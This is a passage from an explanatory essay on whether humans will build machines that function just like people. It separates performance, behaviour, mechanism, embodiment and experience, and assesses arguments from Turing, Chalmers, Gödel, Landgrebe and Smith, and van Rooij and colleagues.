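# Will humans build machines that function just like a human being?

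## What it would mean for a machine to function like a human, and what that requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with machines that do what people do with their minds, such as talking, planning or proving a theorem. Its researchers have wanted to equal or copy human beings since the 1950s, but with different aims. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a computer tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented their General Problem Solver of 1961 as a program that simulates human thought, so they cared about how it reached an answer as well as the answer itself. Nils Nilsson wanted a machine that could do every job people do for pay. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) list these aims among others in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* They complain that "human intelligence"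 has no settled definition, and that writers on AI often fail to separate it from the rest of human psychology, including motives and feelings.

The question of whether humans will ever build a machine that functions just like a human being is ambiguous, because "just like" can mean at least five things. A machine might be like a human in one of these senses but not the others.

### Five targets

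- *Equal performance.* The machine does cognitive tasks, the kind people do with their minds, as well as a person does them.
- *Indistinguishable behaviour.* Nobody who deals with the machine can tell it from a person. It has to make human mistakes and take human pauses, so instant long division would give it away.
- *The same mechanism.* What goes on inside the machine matches what goes on inside a brain, at some stated level of detail.
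- *The same body and development.* The machine senses and moves as a person does, and it comes by its abilities roughly as a child does, by growing up and practising among other people.
- *Subjective experience.* There is something it is like to be the machine, as there is something it is like to have a toothache.

The strongest target is a machine that meets all five. "Human-level" applies only to the performance target and means doing a task as well as a person does, by any method. "Human-like" means producing the result in a similar way to a person. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) calls the two ideas logically independent, since a machine can reach the human level by methods very unlike a person's, and a machine organised like a person can perform badly.

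A machine can outperform people at a task without functioning like them, as chess shows. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player in history, yet ordinary computers beat him. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) remark in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that writing a program far stronger than Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult. Their co-author Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and until recently a leading AI researcher at Meta, is quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* as explaining that computers can explore possible moves and replies faster than brains can, and with more memory. A grandmaster considers far fewer positions and relies on training to recognise which ones are worth examining. The program therefore meets the performance target on one task, but by a different mechanism.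 Its behaviour also differs, because it plays too well to pass for a person. It has no human body and didn't develop through a childhood, and its strength at chess is no evidence that it enjoys winning.

Conversely, a machine can partly meet the developmental target while remaining far below an adult's performance. The iCub, a humanoid robot, is an example. Researchers use it to study development by having it go through stages of learning that psychologists know from children. Dietrich and colleagues stress that it is an experimental platform and that nobody intends it as an artificial child. Philosophers have also long discussed the "zombie", a being that behaves exactly as a person does but feels nothing. They dispute whether such a being is possible, but the idea is coherent enough to treat behaviour and experience as separate targets.

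### What definitions of AGI ask for

Most public argument about human-level machines uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and could do work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001. Current definitions differ a good deal, but nearly all the prominent ones define AGI by how well a system performs.

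*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed. These come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results by grouping tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and AGI requires 100%, so strength in one ability cannot make up for the lack of another. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. The definition deliberately leaves out motor skill and touch. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions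 of AGI, finds the human standard in this one precise but notes that the definition does not settle whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify.

Burnell and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, also use ten abilities, but their list differs and includes social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). They would give unpublished test items to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions, and report where the system falls in the human distribution for each ability. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anybody in it. They set no single pass mark, and they state that the scheme concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so.

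OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is also based on performance, but on paid work rather than test items. Taken literally, it includes plumbing as well as accountancy. It is stricter than the other two because it requires better than human results, but looser because it requires them only on most of the work. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could check whether a system meets it, because the set of jobs to test keeps growing.

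A system could satisfy any of these definitions without resembling a person inside. Some philosophers and scientists think a definition should allow this. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models already qualify as AGI. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they deny that general intelligence requires perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike architecture or superhuman abilities. Subasioglu and Subasioglu instead want a definition based on process, with conditions on how a system is built, such as senses joined in one body and built-in drives that shape what it learns. Their best argument is that a test score depends on both what a system can learn and what it happened to encounter in training, and the two cannot be separated from the score alone.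 A person can fail a test on a subject she never studied without being unintelligent. This measurement problem affects any definition based on tests, although keeping test items private reduces it, but it does not show that a machine must think like a person to be intelligent.

Claims that AGI has arrived are hard to compare because its definitions differ so much. In the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser notes that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. He also distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is, which discussions of AGI tend to conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

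### Whether people are general

LeCun rejects the assumption behind all this, that human intelligence is general. He said on a podcast late in 2025 that general intelligence makes no sense as a concept, because people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but argued that a system with an architecture like the brain's can in theory learn anything computable (anything a step-by-step procedure could work out), given enough time, memory and data. He added that Carlsen may not play perfect chess, but that people invented both chess and the airliner with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

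Goldfeder and colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that the brain can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems because its memory, time and attention are finite. They think this holds even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a universal computer, which they consider far from obvious. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

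The two sides disagree less about people than about whether the definition should assume unlimited time and memory. If it does, the standard may be too easy to meet. Dietrich and colleagues observe that a laptop can compute anything computable, up to its resources, and nobody would call a laptop an AGI. Hassabis can reply that he spoke of *learning* anything computable, which is much more than a bare laptop does. If the definition does not assume unlimited time and memory, the standard is impossible to meet, since any finite mind covers a vanishing fraction of all possible problems. That people also fall short then tells us nothing particular about people. Either way, a machine just like a human being would have human limits and would not need to be general in any sense in which people are not. If LeCun's argument succeeds, such a machine has less to match, and the argument gives no reason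 to think that matching humans is out of reach. It is an argument against making that the goal, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that mimicking humans is too limited a goal for AI.

### Neurons and artificial networks

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons (Zanichelli, Schons et al., *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, 2025). A neuron is a cell that keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage, and when it passes a threshold the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that runs along the cell's output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, which are junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes them. Neuroscientists regard these changes as a main basis of learning and memory.

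An artificial neural network keeps only the outline of this. Its units are numbers inside a computer. A unit takes inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

An artificial neuron adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights that correspond to synaptic strengths, and passes the sum through a function that may simply turn negative sums into zero. The usual kind of network has no spikes or chemistry. Its design comes from a simplified neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. Dietrich and colleagues point out that when AI researchers turned to networks in the 1980s, they built on that simplification rather than on the neuroscience of their own day.

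Training sets the weights. The network produces an output, and a formula measures the error *L*, the distance between that output and the wanted one. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards from the output to find how much a small change in each weight would change the error, and each weight moves a little in the direction that reduces it:

new *w* = *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The error falls over many repetitions. Dietrich and colleagues find no convincing evidence that brains use backpropagation, but they mention work suggesting that predictive coding, in which a network keeps predicting its own input, may approximate it.

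*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) describes how developers usually train the large models behind today's chatbots. They first pre-train a model on a vast body of text and other data, where a language model's task is to predict the next piece of text. They then fine-tune it on selected examples to fit its intended use, and train it further on human ratings to steer it towards answers that people prefer. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, whereas a brain keeps changing with use.

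### Simulation and emulation

A computer program can copy a pendulum clock in two ways. One program looks up the time and draws the hands in the right place. Another calculates how the pendulum swings and each gear turns, then draws the hands where the gears put them. Both show the right time under ordinary conditions. But if the room warms up and the pendulum lengthens, only the second program runs slow, as the real clock would.

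Zanichelli and colleagues draw the same line for brains. A simulation matches a system's outputs but may not reproduce the causes inside it, while an emulation matches the outputs *by* reproducing the internal dynamics, at a chosen level of biological detail. At minimum, they require a brain emulation to cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses (a connectome), represent the different types of cell, and run on the timescale of spikes. It may treat each neuron as a single point, ignoring the shape of its branches. To count as "whole brain", it has to include at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. Researchers therefore need to be able to record a brain's activity, reconstruct its wiring, and build models from both.

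In Donoso's notation, *B*(*t*) is everything a person's brain does over time, and *A*(*t*) is what the person observably does, such as writing or speaking. Text is part of *A*(*t*) and preserves only some of the information about the brain activity that produced it. When today's AI systems train on text, they learn to continue *A*(*t*), but nothing in the training requires them to reproduce *B*(*t*). In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, they are simulations. They may still come to resemble the brain in some respects, but someone would have to examine their internal workings to find out.

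### Six conditions

For a machine to meet the strongest target, six things have to be true together.

1. Human function is wholly physical. Nothing that a person does or undergoes depends on something outside the physical world.
2. A machine can reproduce that function accurately enough. There is some level of detail, whether whole neurons or the molecules inside them, at which a copy works as the original does.
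3. People can obtain the data such a copy needs, by measuring brains, or else can find a learning process that arrives at the same result without the measurements.
4. There is enough computing power, and enough energy to run it.
5. People can supply a suitable body and a history of experience, since a human adult is the product of both.
6. Somebody wants to build the machine, and neither cost nor law nor anything else stops them.

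Part of this list matches the assumptions behind copying a brain in software, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out in *Whole Brain Emulation*. MIRI's *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview with a neuroscientist who works on such copying, names eight of them, none of which concerns whether anyone wants to build the copy. Physicalism is the first condition above. Five others spell out what "accurately enough" involves. One is computability, and another is multiple realisability, the idea that different materials can carry the same mental process. Non-organicism holds that knowing the parts and their interactions is enough, without understanding the whole. Scale separation holds that the details below some intermediate level can be ignored, and component tractability that the parts at that level are simple enough to model. Simulation tractability concerns computing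 power. Brain-centredness weakens the body condition, because it holds that a copy needs only some of the body's workings.

Weaker targets need less. All of them need computing, energy and a willing builder, so the table leaves those out.

| Target | What it can do without | What it needs only in a weaker form |
|---|---|---|
| Equal performance | Wholly physical human function; a human body and history | Reproduction of results only; any learning process that works |
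| Indistinguishable behaviour | Wholly physical human function; a body, if all contact is by text | Reproduction of outward behaviour, slips and delays included |
| The same mechanism | Nothing outright | Enough of a body to give the brain its usual inputs |
| The same body and development | Wholly physical human function | Reproduction of the body and the course of learning, not of the brain's workings |
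| Subjective experience | Depends on what produces experience | Depends on what produces experience |

Two of the entries need qualifying. If some part of human thinking were not physical, a machine could still match the results another way, but only if they did not depend on that part. Some also dispute the claim that performance needs no body. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues defend it with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. But Hawking grew up with a working body and fell ill as a young man, so his case is good evidence that a developed mind can do without movement, but much weaker evidence that a mind can develop without it.

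The row for experience stays open because people disagree about what experience depends on. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, so on their view a machine that reproduced the right functions would have experience, whatever it was made of. People who tie experience to living tissue would say that the same machine might meet every other target and feel nothing. Both sides can hold that experience is physical, so physicalism does not settle the disagreement. Goldfeder and colleagues leave experience out of their definition of machine intelligence because, they argue, it gives engineers no test that a machine could fail.

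## Whether a machine could compute what a brain does

Two of the six conditions are matters of principle. Human function has to be wholly physical, and some machine has to be able to reproduce it accurately enough. The main arguments that a machine could reproduce it are based on the general abilities of computers, on physics, or on evolution. Critics have answered with mathematical arguments against different conditions. Some deny that a computer could reproduce human thought at all. Others accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the brain's work is physical or computable, but deny that anyone could ever find the right program.

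### Turing's argument from universal machines

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asked whether some imaginable digital computer could do well in his game of written conversation. He began with discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks round to a new position once a second unless somebody holds a lever, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A small table describes this machine completely, because the present position and the lever together fix the next position. Anyone with the table can predict what the wheel will do, and so can a computer with the table in its memory. His reasoning comes to this:

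1. A digital computer with enough memory and speed, and the right program, can mimic any discrete-state machine.
2. The nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, since a small difference in the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what follows.
3. A digital computer can nevertheless give the same *sort* of answers as a continuous machine, so that an interrogator cannot tell the two apart.
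4. So a digital computer with enough memory and speed, and the right program, could pass for a person in written conversation.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about continuous machines. Turing defended it with the differential analyser, a calculating machine of his day that worked with continuously varying quantities. Such a machine gives a slightly inaccurate value for π, and a digital computer could not predict exactly what that value would be. But the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

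The example shows that a good imitation need not be a prediction, but not that a brain is as easy to imitate as a calculator. Turing did not claim that it was. He said he believed that some future computer would succeed, and asked only that people keep conjectures separate from proved facts.

### Procedures and physical systems

Writers on the mind often cite the Church-Turing thesis to support the claim that a machine could compute what a brain does. The thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is about effective methods, which are procedures that a person could carry out with pencil and paper by following rules, without any insight. It holds that a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, can carry out every such procedure. Nobody can apply the thesis to the brain without first showing that what the brain does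 is a procedure of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that people often misunderstand the thesis, particularly in recent philosophy of mind. The philosopher Pigliucci (2013) complains that defenders of the computational view of the mind invoke it as if mathematicians had proved them right.

An argument from physics needs a stronger claim, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computing machine that works by finite means can perfectly simulate any physical system that could exist in finite form. Ordinary Turing machines cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which computes with quantum states.

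The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that somebody might one day prove Deutsch's principle from the laws of physics, which nobody could do for Turing's informal arguments. He recommends asking for simulation to any chosen accuracy instead of perfect simulation, and counting quantum computers as computers. Quantum computers can simulate only what ordinary computers can simulate in principle, but they can quickly simulate some quantum processes that would take an ordinary computer hopelessly long.

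Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, lay out the argument from physics in order to attack it:

1. The human brain is a physical system that exists in finite form.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, the operator *U*(*t*) = *e*^(−*iHt*/*ħ*) turns the starting state of a closed system into its state at time *t*. Here *H* describes the energies and interactions of the parts, and *ħ* is a constant of nature.
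3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change to any accuracy.
4. So nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating a brain.

If the argument works, it supports a stronger conclusion than Turing's does, because a simulation of this kind would reproduce the brain's mechanism as well as a person's conversation. The argument has two weaknesses. Deutsch's principle is widely accepted but is still a conjecture. A living brain is also not a closed system, so the simulation would have to include a body and surroundings, or a substitute for them.

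### Copying the brain or repeating evolution

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two arguments that people will build a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which is what he means by "AI". Chalmers is a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. His emulation argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine, a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways.
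2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. "Before long" means within centuries, and "defeaters" are disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. The emulation only has to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour.

Each premise has its opponents. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a copy of the brain might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so it leaves open whether the copy would have subjective experience. Someone could also deny that the brain is a machine because a non-physical mind acts on it. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that non-physical processes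 steer behaviour in ways no machine could imitate. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

The premise about capacity is the most open to doubt. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes to any desired accuracy, and partly by pointing to the progress of science, to which he sees no limit in this area. The first claim is about what is possible, not when it will happen. The second is an extrapolation that is reasonable over centuries but doesn't prove the premise.

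His evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. But evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate. Luck is hard to rule out because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, which makes our existence weak evidence about the odds. Engineers don't have to repeat that luck, however, since they have a finished brain to study. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people could build a machine with human-level intelligence. The machine might work differently from a brain, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

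### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of logic to argue that people are more sophisticated than any machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose argued similarly in the 1990s. The theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931, is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. For any such system *S* that includes enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to build a sentence *G* that amounts to "*S* does not prove this sentence". If *S* proved *G*, it would also prove that it proves *G*, which contradicts *G*. So if *S* is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it does not prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.

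The argument against machines goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine reproduces everything a human mathematician can prove. A machine follows fixed rules, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system *S*.
2. The machine cannot prove *G*, provided that *S* is consistent.
3. The mathematician can see that *G* is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine does not reproduce her after all. The same goes for any other machine.

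The argument is wrong to claim that she can see that *G* is true. Gödel's reasoning shows her only that if *S* is consistent, then *G* is true. Ordinary formal systems of this strength can prove the same conditional about themselves, so it gives her no advantage. To conclude that *G* is true, she also has to know that *S*, which stands for all of her own mathematical reasoning, is consistent. Nobody knows that their own reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system for arithmetic on principles he thought secure, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

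Turing had answered the objection before Lucas made it. He granted that for every computer there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer, such as whether a certain other machine, suitably related to the first, will ever answer "Yes" to anything. But he noted that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of such limits. People often give wrong answers themselves, so they have little reason to be pleased when a machine gives one. And a person who finds a question that one machine can't answer correctly has not outdone all machines, since another machine may be able to answer it.

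Defenders of the argument can say that human errors are slips, and that what counts is what mathematicians would accept after unlimited careful checking. But then the argument is about idealised mathematicians, and nobody knows that they are consistent either. A machine just like a human being would have to make human mistakes, and Gödel's theorem does not restrict a reasoner who sometimes contradicts herself. A computer can also follow its program faithfully and still print contradictory statements. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where a part fails, from errors of conclusion, where a machine in perfect order prints a false statement such as "0 = 1".

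According to Chalmers, Penrose holds that the brain is a mechanical system, but one that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. Even if Penrose were right, people might build an artificial device that used the same processes. This device would be a machine, though not a computer in the usual sense. But if Nielsen is right that ordinary computers can in principle simulate quantum processes, however slowly, then Penrose's view requires the brain to depend on something beyond present quantum theory.

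### Complex systems and ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical and call their position a version of strict materialism. They also accept that a computer could run a model of the brain if somebody supplied one, but they deny, in this essay and in two editions of a book, that anybody ever will. They argue that the brain is a complex system, which they define as one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no stable set of possible states, and that such systems cannot be modelled. Their main evidence for both claims is a statistical property called non-ergodicity.

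A process is *ergodic* if following one copy of it for long enough gives the same average as looking at many copies at once. For a changing quantity *X*(*t*), this means that

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* grows without limit,

where E[*X*] is the average over all copies. Dice are ergodic, because throwing one die a thousand times gives about the same average as throwing a thousand dice once. In a *non-ergodic* process, the long-run average along one path does not exist or differs from the average over copies, so what one observer sees depends on where that path began and what has happened on it.

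Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly bets her whole wealth, and each round multiplies it by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many players grows by a factor of

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

per round, or 5%. But one player who stays in the game wins about half her rounds and loses about half, so her wealth typically changes by

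√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

per round, a fall of about 5%. A single win followed by a single loss already turns £100 into £90. After a hundred rounds, the average player who began with £100 has about £13,000, while a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has about 50 pence. A few extraordinarily lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

The connection with AI lies in training, which looks for a function *f* with a small average error on *n* past examples,

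*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *ℓ* measures the error on one example. What matters in use is the expected error on new examples, *R*(*f*) = E[*ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *y*)]. The first is a good guide to the second only if the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. From this Landgrebe and Smith build their case:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, and such a system behaves non-ergodically.
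2. A computer can only run a model, which people either write down as equations or derive from past data by machine learning.
3. Nobody can write the equations for a whole brain. It would take the interactions and the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, as well as the environment.
4. Nobody can derive the model from data, because past data from a non-ergodic process do not come from the same distribution as future data.
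5. So no computer will ever reproduce human intelligence.

The gamble is weak evidence that non-ergodic systems cannot be modelled. It is non-ergodic, but a program of a few lines can simulate it, and the calculation above describes its long-run behaviour exactly. The players' wealth drifts, but the rule that generates it stays the same from round to round. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this and reply that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack such regularity. But then their argument depends on the lack of a stable rule rather than on non-ergodicity, and they would have to show that brains lack one at every level of detail. Neurons and synapses plausibly follow stable rules, even if a person's life as a whole does not.

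If the world changes after a system is trained, a small error in training no longer guarantees a small error later. The later error may still be small, especially if the system goes on learning, so the lack of a guarantee does not by itself show that the system is bound to fail.

People face the same difficulty, because a brain too can draw only on the past, through its own experience and what evolution built into it. If data from the past could not prepare any system for a changing world, people could not cope with new situations either. Landgrebe and Smith grant that brains do cope, without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. They answer that a brain does this without a mathematical model, whereas a computer has only mathematical models. But evolution produced brains without a model of the brain or of the future, so a system that copes can arise without one. As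 materialists, they also think that the brain copes by physical means. A program that reproduced the brain's parts and their connections would not need a theory of the whole. The mathematics of ergodicity does not settle whether people can learn enough about the parts, which is a question for neuroscience.

Landgrebe and Smith also reply to the argument from physics by saying that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic process and would not predict an open environment. This is true, but a machine just like a human being only has to behave as *a* person might, which doesn't require such predictions. An identical twin who moves abroad soon leads a different life from her sister, and both remain fully human. Turing made the same point with his π example.

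The figure of 10²⁶ particles matters only if a copy has to follow every particle. Landgrebe and Smith think that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system working, and they mention drugs and psychiatric illness, where disturbing part of the system already does harm. This is good evidence that a copy must include the chemistry on which drugs act, but not that it must follow every particle. A slight fever disturbs the motion of practically every molecule in the brain, yet most people with one can still hold a conversation.

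Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion proves too much in another way. They count all of inanimate nature among the complex systems whose behaviour models cannot capture, yet engineers and weather forecasters model it successfully every day. They concede that partial models exist, and give the mostly correct syntax of language models as an example. If partial models can be that good, the dispute is about how much they can capture. Landgrebe and Smith separately argue that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI systems can do, but acknowledge that flawed benchmarks would not prove their thesis.

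### Whether a machine could learn to be human-like

Copying a brain is one route, and learning from examples of human behaviour is another. Theorems on universal approximation, which George Cybenko and a team led by Kurt Hornik published in 1989, seem to favour the second. Take any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error *ε* > 0. There is then a neural network *g* with a single layer of units between input and output that stays within *ε* of *f* everywhere in the region. The network has the form

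*g*(*x*) = *C* · *σ*(*Ax* + *b*),

where *A*, *b* and *C* hold the weights and constants, and *σ* is the simple function that each unit applies. Almost any *σ* will do, provided that it is not a polynomial. So if intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it.

Landgrebe and Smith correctly observe that the theorem guarantees only that the right weights exist, not that training on finite data will find them. The theorem also covers only a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs, and they doubt that human behaviour is such a function. They concede that the capacity of networks is not the obstacle. The remaining question is whether anyone could find the weights in a reasonable time.

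Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that finding a program that works like a human mind is intractable, meaning that the work required grows explosively with the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, a method that needs *n*² steps takes 10,000 steps. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰, which would keep a computer doing a billion steps a second busy for some 40 trillion years. They show that the problem is "NP-hard", which means that no fast method for solving it exists unless an assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept is false. They do not deny that thinking is computation, and they allow that a brain's own computations are tractable. This is consistent with their result because a program can be easy to run even when it is hard to find. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory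 of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes a common view in cognitive science, the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that human abilities must run in realistic time on limited resources.

In their thought experiment, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution *D* of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with something a person might do in it. The samples contain no errors, she may use any learning method present or future, and a suitable program certainly exists. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

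Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of human-like ones in situation *s*. The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the success rate of a random guess, and *ε*(*n*) is a small improvement on it. If one behaviour in four is human-like, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time, and she only has to do slightly better. She doesn't have to succeed every time she tries, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

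The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast method for one problem would also give a fast method for another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. It provides samples of *n*-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts the label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then reason as follows:

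1. Suppose that some fast method *M* solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and feed its samples to *M*, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program that *M* returns on fresh samples, repeat the whole procedure many times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it does not, then almost certainly none exists, because *M* would have found something better than chance.
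5. So *M* would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. That is impossible, so there is no such method *M*.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. It describes present systems as decoys, which look human only until somebody tests them rigorously. It also argues that engineers could not build the abilities one at a time and join them up, because that would be a fast method for building the whole, and the paper argues that no such method exists.

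The trouble is in the second step, where *D* changes meaning, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. In Dr. Ingenia's problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, it is any distribution a computer can sample quickly, and *M* has to work on all of them. A method could work on human behaviour and fail on Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case no contradiction follows. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves call Perfect-vs-Chance somewhat unnatural and say it has no special connection to human cognition. They have proved that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution, which computer scientists have known in broad outline since the 1980s.

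Guerzhoy illustrates this by deriving an absurd conclusion from the same proof. If "human behaviour" is replaced throughout with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, the reasoning is unchanged. It would then follow that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but neural networks have done so since 2012. One could also substitute an even easier task, such as sorting images by whether their average brightness is above a certain value.

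Human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and what people see has the structure of natural images. Such structure can make a problem easy even when its general form is hard. Guerzhoy compares this to satisfiability, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of many variables so as to meet a list of conditions. The problem is intractable in general, but there is a fast method for cases where no condition involves more than two variables. Learning methods can also suit the structure of their subject. Convolutional networks learn photographs easily because applying the same small pattern detector all over an image suits the structure of photographs. A method's built-in preference for some patterns over others is called its inductive bias.

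One could defend the proof by arguing that people with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, including ones such as encryption, whose results nobody could learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that it is far from obvious that people can carry out *arbitrary* procedures. When they do write out a long calculation, the written steps may make the learning easier. If the data leave out a secret key, learning is impossible, but the task is no longer natural or interesting. No human observer could learn it either, so it would not separate machines from people.

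Guerzhoy is right that the proof does not establish its conclusion, but he does not claim to have shown the opposite. Nobody has proved that human behaviour has a structure that makes it learnable, and engineers may never find the right inductive biases. Children provide some evidence that it is learnable, since they come to behave like the people around them after a finite number of examples. But evolution gave children their starting point, and engineers would have to find an equally good one.

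Even a sound version of the proof would not rule out human-level machines. Van Rooij and colleagues apply their result to "human(-like or -level)" systems, but Dr. Ingenia's program succeeds only when it does what a person might do. A program could solve every problem, outperform everyone, and still fail her test completely because no person would use its methods or give its answers.

### What "possible in principle" leaves undecided

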